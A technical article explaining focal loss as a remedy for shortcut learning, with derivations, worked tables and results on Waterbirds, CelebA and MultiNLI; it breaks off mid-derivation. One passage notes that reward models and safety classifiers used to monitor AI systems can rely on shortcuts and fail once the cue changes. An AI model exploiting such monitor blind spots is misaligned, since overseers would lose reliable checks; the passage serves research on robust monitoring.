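# Focal loss as a remedy for shortcut learning: reweighting training toward hard minority examples

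## What problem is the focal term meant to solve?

Focal loss is a way of training classifiers, which are programs that assign inputs to a fixed set of labels. It multiplies the usual penalty on each training example by a factor that shrinks as the classifier gives the correct label a higher probability. Examples the classifier already handles well then have little effect, and training is driven mostly by the ones it gets wrong. *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (Lin, Goyal and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method for software that finds objects in photographs. The kind of detector it addresses evaluates between 10,000 and 100,000 candidate locations per image. Nearly all of them are empty background, and the combined penalty from the easy background locations can outweigh the penalty from the few that contain an object.

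Other researchers have since tried the same formula on a different problem, shortcut learning. A classifier can score well by relying on a cue that merely accompanies the right answer in most of its training data, but it then fails wherever the cue and the answer don't match. The few training examples where they don't match resemble the few objects among mostly background in Lin's problem. Rajič, Stresec and colleagues (2022) drew that comparison in *Using Focal Loss to Fight Shallow Heuristics*, where they tried focal loss on language data.

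### How an average hides a failure

A classifier takes an input, say a photograph, and gives each possible label a probability. Write p_t for the probability it gives to the label that the example carries in the training data. The standard classification loss, cross-entropy, is -log(p_t). With natural logarithms it is 0 when p_t is 1, about 0.05 when p_t is 0.95, and about 3.0 when p_t is 0.05. Training adjusts the classifier's parameters θ to make the average of these losses over all n examples as small as possible:

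$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log p_{t,i}$$

This procedure goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Every example has the same weight, 1/n, whatever it shows.

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, a dataset that makes the problem easy to see. Its images show birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto new backgrounds, with each bird labelled a waterbird (gulls, pelicans, mallards) or a landbird. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear against water and 95% of the landbirds against land. The other 5% of each kind have the opposite background.

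A classifier that responds only to the background might assign a probability of 0.95 to "waterbird" when the background is water and 0.95 to "landbird" when it is land. Its loss is 0.05 on the 95% of images where the background matches the bird and 3.0 on the 5% where it doesn't, for an average of about 0.20. A classifier that gave both labels even odds on every image would have a loss of 0.69, so using the background alone removes about 70% of the loss from guessing. Using the bird's features could still reduce the loss, since three quarters of what remains comes from the 5% of exceptions. But the average loss doesn't distinguish this classifier from one that recognizes birds and makes occasional random mistakes with the same confidence.

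The background here is a *shortcut*, a cue that predicts the label on most training data but isn't part of what the label means. The bird's appearance is the *intended feature*, the property the classifier is supposed to use. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects many cases from outside the laboratory. Image classifiers recognised cows on grassland but missed them on beaches. A pneumonia detector did well on X-rays from the hospitals in its training data and surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and relied heavily on that hospital's rate of pneumonia to make its predictions.

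Crossing the two bird labels with the two backgrounds gives four groups. The largest, landbirds on land, has 3,498 of the 4,795 training images (73.0%), according to *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). Waterbirds on water add more than a thousand. The shortcut works on these two *majority groups*. The *minority groups* are landbirds on water, with fewer than 200 images going by the 95:5 split, and waterbirds on land, the smallest group, with 56 images (1.2% of the training set). Any image in a minority group is a *counter-example*, a correctly labelled example on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

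Because so few images are counter-examples, researchers in this field report *worst-group accuracy* next to the average. They compute accuracy separately within each group and keep the lowest figure:

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{wg}}(h) = \min_{g}\ \frac{1}{|D_g|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_g} \mathbf{1}[h(x)=y]$$

Here h is the classifier, D_g is the set of examples in group g, and the indicator is 1 when the prediction matches the label. The background-only classifier has an average accuracy of 95% and a worst-group accuracy of zero. Real networks fall in between. Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on Waterbirds with ERM. Its average test accuracy was 97.3%, with groups weighted by their share of the training set, but its worst-group test accuracy was 60.0%, even though it had fitted every training image, including all 56 waterbirds on land.

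An ordinary test set does not reveal shortcut learning. Researchers usually split one pool of data at random into a training part and a test part, so a cue that works in the first also works in the second. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with a toy task of telling stars from moons, in which stars always appear at the top right or bottom left of the picture and moons in the other two corners. Rules based on shape and location both solve the task, and so does counting white pixels, because the moons are smaller. All three rules do equally well on test images from the same source, and only pictures with the objects moved or resized tell them apart. The simple network in their demonstration had learned location. They argue that a bigger dataset does not cure the problem, because the same natural regularities, such as cows mostly standing on grass, are present in large collections as well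 as small ones.

The stars-and-moons task also shows a limit of focal loss. No training picture in that toy task contradicted the location rule, so no reweighting could have helped. Waterbirds is a more hopeful case because its training set does contain examples that contradict the shortcut, though only a few.

People who use one model to monitor another often judge the monitor by its accuracy on held-out examples. This applies to reward models, which score an AI system's answers during training, and to safety classifiers, which flag harmful text. If a model relies on a shortcut, that accuracy lasts only while the cue and the target occur together. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) describes classifiers of toxic comments that associate mentions of certain races or religions with toxicity, because the two coincide in the training data, and that then perform badly on harmless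 comments mentioning the same people. A 2026 experiment measured a similar effect in a language model trained on preferences. Researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model, to recommend the better of two hotels. Price, star rating, amenities and distance from the convention centre determined which hotel was better. Street number, lobby size and staff count were irrelevant, but in the training pairs such details had a 0.99 correlation with the right answer. The model chose correctly 92% of the time while that correlation held, 74% when the researchers removed it and 64% when they reversed it. Testing only on held-out pairs from the same source would have shown just the 92%. The hotels were synthetic and the correlation unusually strong, so the size of the drop can't be used to predict how deployed systems would perform.

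### The datasets

Four datasets recur in experiments on this problem. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, the task is to tell blond hair from other hair, and the shortcut is gender, since few of the blond people are men. MultiNLI contains sentence pairs for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a first sentence (the premise) entails a second (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. Crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses and often used "no", "never", "nobody" or "nothing" to create a contradiction, so negation words became a cue for the contradiction label. Sagawa and colleagues trained networks with ERM on these two datasets and Waterbirds, with the following results on test data.

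| Dataset | Training examples | Shortcut | Smallest training group | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4,795 | background | 56 waterbirds on land | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| CelebA | 162,770 | gender | 1,387 blond men | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI | 206,175 | negation words | 1,521 entailments with a negation word | 82.5% | 65.7% |

The CelebA network was less than 50% accurate on its worst group, though its average accuracy would have looked respectable. MultiNLI fits the set slightly less well, because Yang and colleagues, who sorted twelve datasets by type of skew, classify it as a case of a rare attribute rather than a spurious correlation (the usual technical name for the link between a shortcut and a label). A result on MultiNLI may therefore bear less directly on shortcuts than a result on Waterbirds.

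HANS, the fourth, serves mainly as a test set for models trained on MultiNLI. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) created it in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* to catch models that follow superficial rules about sentence structure. The broadest rule, word overlap, is to assume that a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its own words. This often works, but it fails on the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" with the hypothesis "The doctor paid the actor", which uses only words from the premise but reverses who paid whom. HANS has 30,000 pairs generated from templates, and the rules give the right answer on half of them, so a model that only follows the rules scores 50%. The four models tested in the paper did well on MultiNLI's own test set but mostly scored under 10% on the HANS pairs that break the rules.

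McCoy and colleagues also counted the MultiNLI training pairs that bear on the word-overlap shortcut, and found 2,158 that support it and 261 that contradict it. Of those 261, 133 have a negation in the premise and none in the hypothesis ("I don't care" against "I care"). A model could classify those 133 correctly by learning a second shortcut, "a negation in the premise alone means contradiction", without giving up the first, so a counter-example to one shortcut can be an easy case for another.

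### Three ways to weight an example

If the average gives the minority too small a say, an obvious remedy is to change the weights in the average. Statisticians have long done this under the name of importance weighting. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, give the standard form. Suppose the data come from a distribution p, but one cares about performance under another distribution q. Multiplying each example's contribution by the ratio q(x)/p(x) corrects for the difference:

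$$\mathbb{E}_{p}\!\left[\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,f(x)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[f(x)\right]$$

When f is the loss, training on weighted data from p has the same objective as training on unweighted data from q. The term is now commonly used for almost any scheme that multiplies each example's loss by a weight. These schemes differ in the information they use to set the weight.

The simplest way to weight training examples is by class. About 23% of the Waterbirds training images show waterbirds, so balancing the two labels means weighting each waterbird a little over three times as heavily as each landbird. This is the standard remedy for class imbalance, but it does not address the shortcut, because waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land get the same weight and the first group still outnumbers the second by nineteen to one. Lin and colleagues ran into the same limitation in object detection,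 where a class weight balanced objects against background but did not depend on whether a piece of background was easy or hard.

A second kind of weight depends on the group. *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) studies weighting each example's loss by 1/p_g, where p_g is the share of training examples in its group. In Waterbirds, one waterbird on land then counts as much as 62 landbirds on land, and all four groups contribute equally. In the weighted data, both types of bird appear equally often on land and on water, so the background no longer predicts the type of bird.

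Weighting by group requires someone to know what the shortcut is and record it for every training example. For the toxic-comment task, as Liu and colleagues point out, that means annotating each comment with every demographic identity it mentions. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, note that in many real applications the groups are unlabeled and no one knows how they formed, which rules out weighting by group.

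Focal loss takes its weight from a third source, how hard the example is for the model. The focal factor, (1 - p_t)^gamma, depends only on p_t and an exponent, gamma, that sets how strongly to discount easy examples. If a network relies on the background, a waterbird on land has a low p_t and keeps nearly its full weight, while the thousands of landbirds on land have a high p_t and lose most of theirs. Nobody has to identify the shortcut or label a group. Rajič and colleagues stress that the method works with any model and any dataset and requires only swapping one loss function for another. Class and group weights stay fixed throughout training, whereas the focal factor changes as the model changes, so an example that was hard early in training may count for almost nothing later.

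Group weighting relies on someone having marked the minority, while focal loss assumes that the examples with a low p_t are the counter-examples to the shortcut. That assumption was fairly safe in object detection, where most of the easy examples were background and the rare class was the one of interest. In Waterbirds, the rare images share their label with a much larger group, and the focal factor is the same whether a photograph has a low p_t because the bird stands on the wrong background, because a branch hides half of it, or because someone gave it the wrong label.

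## How does the focal factor change the loss, the gradient and the best prediction?

In 2017 the most accurate object detectors worked in two stages. They first selected one or two thousand promising regions of an image, which removed most of the background, and then classified only those. One-stage detectors skipped the selection and classified every box in a dense grid over the image. They could be faster and simpler but were less accurate, which Lin and colleagues attributed to the large number of easy background boxes.

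They tested this explanation on COCO, a standard collection of photographs with labelled objects, using their own one-stage detector, RetinaNet. The usual measure on COCO is average precision, a score out of 100 that rises when a detector finds more objects and raises fewer false alarms. With ordinary cross-entropy, the network at first diverged during training. It trained properly once they set its starting output to a 1% probability that each box contained an object, and average precision was then 30.2. Giving the object class more weight raised it to 31.1. With the same network, focal loss at a gamma of 2 reached 34.0.

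### The loss and the class weight

For two classes, objects and background, RetinaNet's version of focal loss is

$$\mathrm{FL}(p_t) = -\alpha_t\,(1-p_t)^{\gamma}\,\log p_t$$

Here α_t is a fixed class weight, equal to alpha for objects and 1 - alpha for background. Setting gamma to 0 gives class-weighted cross-entropy, and omitting α_t gives plain focal loss.

At a gamma of 2, focal loss reduces the loss on an example with a p_t of 0.9 to a hundredth of its cross-entropy value, and on one with a p_t of about 0.968 to a thousandth. An example with a p_t below 0.5, which the model gets wrong, keeps at least a quarter of its cross-entropy loss.

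Lin and colleagues searched for the best alpha separately at each value of gamma, so a better class weight doesn't explain the rise in average precision from 31.1 to 34.0. The best alpha fell from 0.75 with cross-entropy, where an object box counts three times as much as a background box, to 0.25 at a gamma of 2, where it counts only a third as much. The focal factor had already reduced the background's contribution to the loss so much that extra weight on the objects no longer improved the result. A higher gamma did not always help, and average precision fell back to 32.2 at a gamma of 5.

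"Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection" also measured how the loss was distributed in a trained detector, using about 10 million background boxes and 100,000 object boxes. The hardest fifth of the object boxes accounted for roughly half of the object loss, and changing gamma made little difference to that. Gamma had a much larger effect on the background boxes, where a small fraction carried the vast majority of the loss at a gamma of 2. So in detection the focal factor mainly separates hard examples from easy ones within a single class, the background. A remedy for shortcut learning also has to separate hard examples from easy ones within a class.

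The exact formula seems to matter little. Lin and colleagues tried another loss that also becomes small for well-classified examples, and it scored 33.8 and 33.9 at two settings. They describe focal loss as the opposite of a robust loss, which reduces the influence of examples with large errors. Focal loss therefore calls for caution when some of those errors come from wrong labels.

### The gradient

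Training uses the gradient of the loss to update a network's parameters, so an example's influence depends on the slope of its loss, which the loss's value alone doesn't determine. The network gives the correct label a score s, which it turns into a probability p_t = 1/(1 + e^(-s)). The slope of p_t with respect to s is p_t(1 - p_t), and the slope of cross-entropy with respect to p_t is -1/p_t. Multiplying the two gives a gradient with respect to s of size 1 - p_t.

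For focal loss without a class weight, the product rule yields two terms:

$$\frac{d\,\mathrm{FL}}{dp_t} = -\frac{(1-p_t)^{\gamma}}{p_t} + \gamma\,(1-p_t)^{\gamma-1}\log p_t$$

Multiplying by p_t(1 - p_t) and dropping the sign gives the size of the gradient with respect to the score:

$$\left|\frac{d\,\mathrm{FL}}{ds}\right| = (1-p_t)^{\gamma}\,\bigl(1-p_t-\gamma\,p_t\log p_t\bigr)$$

In the gradient, the term with 1 - p_t is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by the focal factor. The term with the logarithm arises because the focal factor itself depends on p_t. Raising p_t reduces the loss by shrinking both -log(p_t) and the factor in front of it. A fixed importance weight would not produce this second term, so using focal loss is not the same as multiplying every cross-entropy gradient by (1 - p_t)^gamma.

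Dividing by 1 - p_t gives the ratio of the focal gradient to the cross-entropy gradient:

$$g(p_t) = (1-p_t)^{\gamma} - \gamma\,p_t\,(1-p_t)^{\gamma-1}\log p_t$$

Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, prove that this ratio relates the two gradients for the weights of a network's last layer. It also holds for every other parameter by the chain rule, because both losses depend on the network only through p_t. The table gives the ratio at a gamma of 2, calculated from the formula rather than measured in experiments.

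| p_t | Focal factor | Cross-entropy gradient | Focal gradient | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.13 | 1.19 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 1.22 |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 1.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.0029 | 0.029 |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.000003 | 0.0003 |

Focal loss gives badly misclassified examples a slightly larger gradient than cross-entropy does, although their loss is lower. With gamma = 2, the ratio of the focal loss gradient to the cross-entropy gradient peaks at about 1.22, near a p_t of 0.1, and falls below 1 at a p_t of about 0.30. For easy examples, the ratio approaches (1 + gamma) times the focal factor. At a p_t of 0.9, focal loss therefore reduces an example's loss by 99% but its gradient by about 97%, leaving a gradient nearly three times as large as if it were scaled by the focal factor alone.

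Mukhoti and colleagues use the same curve to explain why gamma can't be very large. When gamma is 7 or above, the ratio is already close to zero at a p_t of about 0.5, so the gradients vanish while the network's predictions are still ambiguous, and training fails.

### A worked example

The next table uses a made-up training set of 1,000 examples, in which a shortcut gives the right answer for 950 and the wrong answer for 50. It adds up the sizes of the examples' gradients at three points that training might pass through, again with a gamma of 2. These figures also come from arithmetic alone.

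| Majority p_t | Minority p_t | Minority share, cross-entropy | Minority share, focal loss | Focal total relative to cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 5% | 5% | 0.60 |
| 0.95 | 0.2 | 46% | 99% | 0.53 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 34% | 98% | 0.0001 |

When every p_t is 0.5, all examples have the same focal factor, so only the class counts and alpha determine the balance between the two classes, whatever the value of gamma. *A time-series classification framework for individual-level absenteeism prediction under severe class imbalance* (2026) makes this point about a model that predicts whether a person will be present or absent. At the start of training, the "present" examples supplied about 127 times as much gradient as the "absent" ones. Focal loss can favour the minority only after the network has begun to give majority examples a higher p_t than minority ones.

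RetinaNet started by giving every box a low probability of containing an object, which makes detection an easier case for focal loss than it first appears. If that probability is 1% and 100 of 100,000 boxes contain objects, the background boxes start with a p_t of 0.99 and the object boxes with a p_t of 0.01. By the same arithmetic, the objects then supply about 9% of the summed gradient size under cross-entropy and 99.7% under focal loss. If every box started at 50%, they would supply 0.1% under either loss. Shortcut learning has no equivalent starting point, because the labels don't show in advance which examples belong to the minority.

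In the second row the network has learned the shortcut, with a p_t of 0.95 on the majority and 0.2 on the counter-examples. Under cross-entropy the minority already contributes 46% of the summed gradient size, because each example's gradient, 1 - p_t, also shrinks as the example becomes easy. Focal loss raises that share to 99%, mostly by shrinking the majority's gradients. The sum for the 950 easy examples falls from 47.5 to 0.35, while the sum for the 50 hard ones rises only from 40 to 46. These sums show which group could have more influence on the next update, but gradients from different examples can point in different directions in parameter space and partly cancel.

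Under focal loss, the third row has nearly the same shares as the second, but the total is about a ten-thousandth of what cross-entropy would give. Even a large share of such a small total may not change the network much, which is a problem for networks that fit every training example.

### The best prediction when only the shortcut is available

A gradient describes the next step of training. To see where the steps lead, suppose a classifier can detect only the shortcut, and that the shortcut points to the right label 95% of the time whichever label it points to. The classifier has to give one probability, q, to the label the shortcut suggests. In 95% of cases p_t is then q, and in the remaining 5% it is 1 - q. The average focal loss is

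$$R(q) = -0.95\,(1-q)^{\gamma}\log q \;-\; 0.05\,q^{\gamma}\log(1-q)$$

When gamma is 0, focal loss is the same as cross-entropy and its minimum is at q = 0.95, so the classifier's confidence matches the reliability of the shortcut. The minimum, found by solving the equation numerically, falls to about 0.84 when gamma is 1, 0.75 when gamma is 2 and 0.63 when gamma is 5. *Improving Calibration by Relating Focal Loss, Temperature Scaling, and Properness* (Komisarenko and Kull, 2024) gives a similar example, in which 80 of 100 identical inputs are positive. Cross-entropy leads to a prediction of 0.8, and focal loss with a gamma of 2 leads to about 0.62.

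The confidence falls but stays above 0.5, so the classifier still follows the shortcut in every case, gets every counter-example wrong, and has a worst-group accuracy of zero. The p_t of a counter-example rises from 0.05 to 0.25. This lowers the minority's ordinary cross-entropy from 3.0 to about 1.4, which looks like progress even though no decision has changed.

Suppose the shortcut-only classifier in the worked example has reached q = 0.95 with cross-entropy and training then continues with focal loss. At first the minority supplies 99% of the summed gradient size, and its gradients push q down. As q falls, the majority examples become harder and their share of the gradient grows. At the optimum of 0.75, the summed gradients from the 950 majority examples and the 50 minority examples are equal and opposite, at about 40.5 each, and q stops changing. Under cross-entropy the two groups also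 balance, but at q = 0.95, with 47.5 each. A classifier with no other feature to use can respond to the minority only by becoming less sure of the shortcut.

Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020), in *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation*, proved that this pattern is general. Focal loss is *classification-calibrated* for every gamma, which means that the prediction that minimises the expected loss for an input gives the highest probability to the label that is truly most likely. This holds because the minimiser keeps the labels in their true order of probability. However, focal loss is not *strictly proper* for any gamma above 0. A loss is strictly proper if only the true probabilities minimise its expected value. Cross-entropy is strictly proper, which is why its optimum in the example is exactly 0.95.

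With two labels, the prediction that minimises focal loss is underconfident unless the true probabilities are 50:50 or one label is certain. With many labels, it can also be overconfident. Charoenphakdee and colleagues found this with as few as five labels, though only when gamma was very small and the predictions were nearly uniform.

### Recovering the true probabilities

The distortion follows a fixed rule, so it is possible to undo it. Let η_i be the true probability of label i for a given input and q_i the probability that minimises focal loss. The predicted probabilities have to add up to 1, so at the minimum it can't pay to move a little probability from one label to another. That requires η_i times the slope of the loss at q_i to be the same for every label. The size of that slope is g(q_i)/q_i, where g is the gradient ratio from before. It follows that η_i is proportional to q_i/g(q_i),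 which gives the formula that Charoenphakdee and colleagues proved:

$$\eta_i = \frac{h(q_i)}{\sum_k h(q_k)}, \qquad h(q) = \frac{q}{g(q)}$$

For the shortcut-only classifier, g is about 0.170 at 0.75 and 1.082 at 0.25, so h is 4.40 and 0.231, and the corrected probability is 4.40/(4.40 + 0.231) = 0.95. With cross-entropy, g is always 1, so the formula changes nothing. The correction has no parameter to tune and never changes which label has the highest probability. For a background-only classifier, it would recover an accurate estimate of how reliable the background is, but the same birds would still be misclassified.

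Charoenphakdee and colleagues tried the formula on synthetic data with three labels, where they knew the true probabilities. Small networks trained with focal loss made about as many errors as those trained with cross-entropy. The focal-loss networks' confidences were too low, more so at a gamma of 5 than at 1, and the formula corrected nearly all of this.

Shah, Cardone and Dytso (2026), in *Functional Properties of the Focal-Entropy*, prove that the best prediction exists, is unique, and moves towards equal probability for every label as gamma grows. For two labels they also give bounds, which are easiest to read as log-odds, log(q/(1 - q)), the score a two-class network computes before converting it to a probability. At the optimum, the predicted log-odds equal the true log-odds divided by a number between gamma and gamma + 1. For a gamma of 2 and a shortcut reliability of 95%, the confidence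 is therefore between 0.73 and 0.81, consistent with the 0.75 above.

Shah and colleagues checked the theory on handwritten digits, in a setting close to the shortcut-only classifier. Their network judged whether a digit was a 1 from only two crude measurements of how the ink was divided, one between the upper and lower halves of the image and one between the left and right. They sorted each measurement into four bins, so only 16 different inputs were possible and many images with different labels produced the same input. After training at a gamma of 1, the network's outputs were within 0.017 of the predicted optimum, so a real network can come close to that optimum, at least with inputs this simple.

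Focal loss generally evens out probabilities, but with four or more labels it can push a very small probability even lower. This has been proved never to happen with two labels, and the same is conjectured for three. It is therefore unlikely to matter on Waterbirds, CelebA or MultiNLI, which have two or three labels.

Komisarenko and Kull explain how training produces the same distortion. They prove that focal loss is equivalent to a strictly proper loss applied after a fixed step that raises the network's confidence. The network learns to give low confidences because this step will raise them again. Bao and Charoenphakdee (2025), in *Calm Composite Losses*, prove a more general result for several losses that are not proper by themselves. In the two-label case, Komisarenko and Kull find that the extra step is almost the same as *temperature scaling*, a common correction that divides all of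 a network's scores by one constant, the temperature. The step multiplies the scores by about 0.95 × gamma + 0.85, or 2.75 at a gamma of 2. Multiplying a score by a positive number can't change its sign, so for a fixed two-label classifier the distortion affects only confidence.

### Why networks trained this way can still be well calibrated

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are right. The usual measure is expected calibration error, which sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. At its focal-loss optimum, the shortcut-only classifier has 75% confidence and 95% accuracy, a calibration error of 20 percentage points. Even so, focal loss is one of the most popular ways to improve calibration in image classification, according to *Where are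 we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025).

Much of that reputation comes from Mukhoti and colleagues, who trained image and text classifiers with several losses and measured calibration on test data before and after temperature scaling. Some of their results for cross-entropy and for focal loss with a gamma of 3 are below.

| Dataset and network | Cross-entropy | Focal loss | Cross-entropy, rescaled | Focal loss, rescaled |
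|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (images), ResNet-50 | 4.35% | 1.48% | 1.35% | 1.42% |
| CIFAR-100 (images), ResNet-50 | 17.52% | 5.13% | 3.42% | 1.97% |
| Tiny-ImageNet (images), ResNet-50 | 15.32% | 1.87% | 5.48% | 1.87% |
| 20 Newsgroups (articles), convolutional network | 17.92% | 8.67% | 2.39% | 3.51% |
| SST (film reviews), Tree-LSTM | 7.37% | 16.05% | 2.62% | 1.78% |

Before temperature scaling, focal loss did much better than cross-entropy on the images but much worse on the film reviews. Scaling removed most of the difference and left cross-entropy slightly better on two of the five datasets. The networks' error rates were mostly similar, so focal loss's gains on images came almost entirely from more accurate confidences.

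The explanation lies in the gap between training and test data. A large network can fit its training labels almost perfectly, and cross-entropy keeps rewarding higher confidence even after every training example is on the right side. Mukhoti and colleagues followed a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and saw its average loss on test images begin to rise late in training. Only the misclassified test images caused the rise, as the network became more and more sure of its wrong answers. Focal loss weakens the gradient once p_t is high, which holds this growth back. They also show that, for a gamma of at least 1, focal loss is an upper bound on a quantity that rewards spread-out predictions:

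$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{focal}} \;\ge\; \mathrm{KL}(y\,\|\,q) - \gamma\,H(q)$$

KL(y‖q) measures how far the prediction q is from the label distribution y, and H(q) is the entropy of the prediction, which is highest when all classes are equally probable. With ordinary labels, which put all the probability on one class, only the correct class's term in the entropy matters.

On this account, the underconfidence caused by focal loss offsets the overconfidence on test data caused by overfitting. Charoenphakdee and colleagues found evidence for this in that networks more able to overfit needed a larger gamma. On CIFAR-10, the best gamma for calibration was 0 for a residual network with 8 layers, 1 for one with 20 layers and 2 for one with 110. When they gave the largest network only a tenth of the data, the best gamma rose to 3.

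Whether focal loss improves calibration depends on the dataset and the network. Charoenphakdee and colleagues found that it gave worse calibration than cross-entropy on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and on most of 30 further datasets. Their recovery formula fixed this on SVHN but made calibration worse under standard training on CIFAR-10, because the large networks used there had not reached the optimum that the formula corrects for. *Uncertainty-Aware Post-Hoc Calibration* (2025) also reports that the benefit of focal loss depends heavily on the network's architecture, and that on one version of CIFAR-100 focal loss did worse than no calibration method.

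*Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) studies language models that train repeatedly on their own output. Focal loss left such a model underconfident, with a calibration error of 0.147, but a rescaling that needed no labels reduced the error to 0.094, about the level of standard training. Even after rescaling, the model's confidence ranked items better than it did under standard training, with an AUROC of 0.750 against 0.699 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Focal loss can therefore change the ordering of a real network's confidence as well as its overall scale, which the analysis of a fixed shortcut-only classifier would not have predicted.

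The main lesson for work on shortcuts is that lower confidence is poor evidence of a better decision rule. In a small test, Mukhoti and colleagues trained a two-parameter linear classifier on artificial data with 10% of the labels flipped, once with cross-entropy and once with focal loss at a gamma of 1. Both losses produced the same decision regions. The cross-entropy classifier made nearly all its mistakes with more than 90% confidence, while the focal-loss classifier made the same kind of mistakes with much less confidence.

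Unlike that linear classifier and the shortcut-only one, a deep network trained on Waterbirds can also use the bird. Each training photograph has a single label, and a sufficiently flexible network can push p_t towards 1 on all of them, including the counter-examples. As Mukhoti and colleagues note, focal loss and cross-entropy then have the same minimum, since both reach zero when every p_t is 1. At that minimum, a network that recognises birds has the same loss as one that uses the background and has memorised the exceptions. If focal loss reduces reliance on the shortcut, it must do so by changing which features the network learns during training, while the majority is already easy and the minority is still hard.

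## Why might focusing on hard examples remove reliance on a shortcut?

Before it reaches that minimum, a network passes through a long stretch in which counter-examples are still hard, and the case for focal loss rests on what it learns there. Rajič and colleagues argue that examples contradicting a shortcut supply too little supervision under cross-entropy, and that focal loss could amplify it. They make two assumptions, that such examples have a low p_t and that an expressive model won't memorise them. Spelled out in full, the argument needs six things to be true:

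1. The network learns the shortcut before the intended feature.
2. The training data contain counter-examples.
3. Counter-examples keep a low p_t once the network has learned the shortcut.
4. Most examples with a low p_t are counter-examples, and not, say, photographs with a wrong label.
5. The network fits the counter-examples by learning the intended feature, not by memorising them.
6. The extra weight lasts long enough to change what the network learns.

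The argument fails if any of these premises is false. The order of learning and the low p_t of counter-examples have been the easiest to check, because both can be observed in ordinary training runs.

### A classifier with two features

In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) studied probably the simplest classifier that relies on a shortcut, a linear one with two inputs. One input always matches the label, and the other matches it only most of the time.

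In one version of the problem, the labels are +1 and -1. The shortcut equals the label on 95% of the examples (the majority) and has the opposite sign on the other 5% (the counter-examples). The intended feature always has the right sign, but its size is only 0.1. The classifier multiplies each feature by a coefficient and adds the two products, so the intended feature needs a coefficient ten times as large to move the score equally far. Let v be the shortcut's contribution to the score, which equals its coefficient, and u the intended feature's contribution, which is a tenth of its coefficient. A majority example then has a margin of u + v and a counter-example has a margin of u - v, so the classifier gets the counter-examples right once u is larger than v.

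Both coefficients start at zero and training uses gradient descent on the full dataset with a step size of 1. If G(m) is the size of the loss's gradient with respect to the score at margin m, each step changes the contributions by

$$\Delta v = 0.95\,G(u+v) - 0.05\,G(u-v)$$

$$\Delta u = 0.01\,\bigl[\,0.95\,G(u+v) + 0.05\,G(u-v)\,\bigr]$$

Every example pushes the intended feature's coefficient up. Majority examples also push the shortcut's coefficient up, while counter-examples push it down. The counter-examples are the only hard examples in the data, and a classifier with two coefficients cannot memorise them, so the only open question is the order and timing of learning. The figures below are approximate solutions of the two equations, with a gamma of 2 for focal loss.

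| Steps | Cross-entropy: u | Cross-entropy: v | Cross-entropy: counter-example p_t | Focal: u | Focal: v | Focal: counter-example p_t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.12 | 2.85 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 1.05 | 0.28 |
| 1,000 | 0.91 | 2.24 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| 10,000 | 3.55 | 1.53 | 0.88 | 1.67 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| 100,000 | 6.04 | 1.48 | 0.99 | 2.62 | 0.53 | 0.89 |

At the first training step, every p_t is 0.5, and the shortcut's contribution grows 90 times as fast as the intended feature's under either loss. Focal loss reduces both changes by about 40% but keeps their ratio the same, so it can't prevent the classifier from learning the shortcut first.

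In the middle of training, the shortcut's coefficient rises until the gradients from the majority and the counter-examples balance. While the intended feature's coefficient is still close to zero, this happens near v = 2.94 for cross-entropy and v = 1.10 for focal loss, the log-odds of the shortcut-only classifier's 95% and 75% confidences. The intended feature's coefficient then keeps rising, but slowly. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) derive this slowdown for cross-entropy in *Complexity Matters*. Once a network has learned a shortcut that is right with probability λ, the gradient on the intended feature falls to 4λ(1 - λ) times what it would have been without the correlation, or 19% for λ = 0.95.

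Focal loss helps because it has let the shortcut's coefficient, v, grow much less than cross-entropy has, so the intended feature's coefficient, u, doesn't have to grow as much to match it. Focal loss pushes u up slightly less hard at this stage, since the bracket in the second equation is 0.081 under focal loss and 0.095 under cross-entropy. As u rises, the majority gets easier, the counter-examples' effect on v outweighs the majority's, and v starts to fall. The counter-examples cross to the correct side after roughly 1,500 steps with focal loss, when u and v are both about 0.77, and after roughly 2,400 steps with cross-entropy, when both are about 1.81.

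**Late training.** Both classifiers now get every example right, but neither coefficient on the shortcut goes to zero. For large margins the gradient shrinks in proportion to e^(-(1 + gamma)m), and setting the two groups' pushes on the shortcut equal gives

$$v \to \frac{1}{2(1+\gamma)}\,\log\frac{0.95}{0.05}$$

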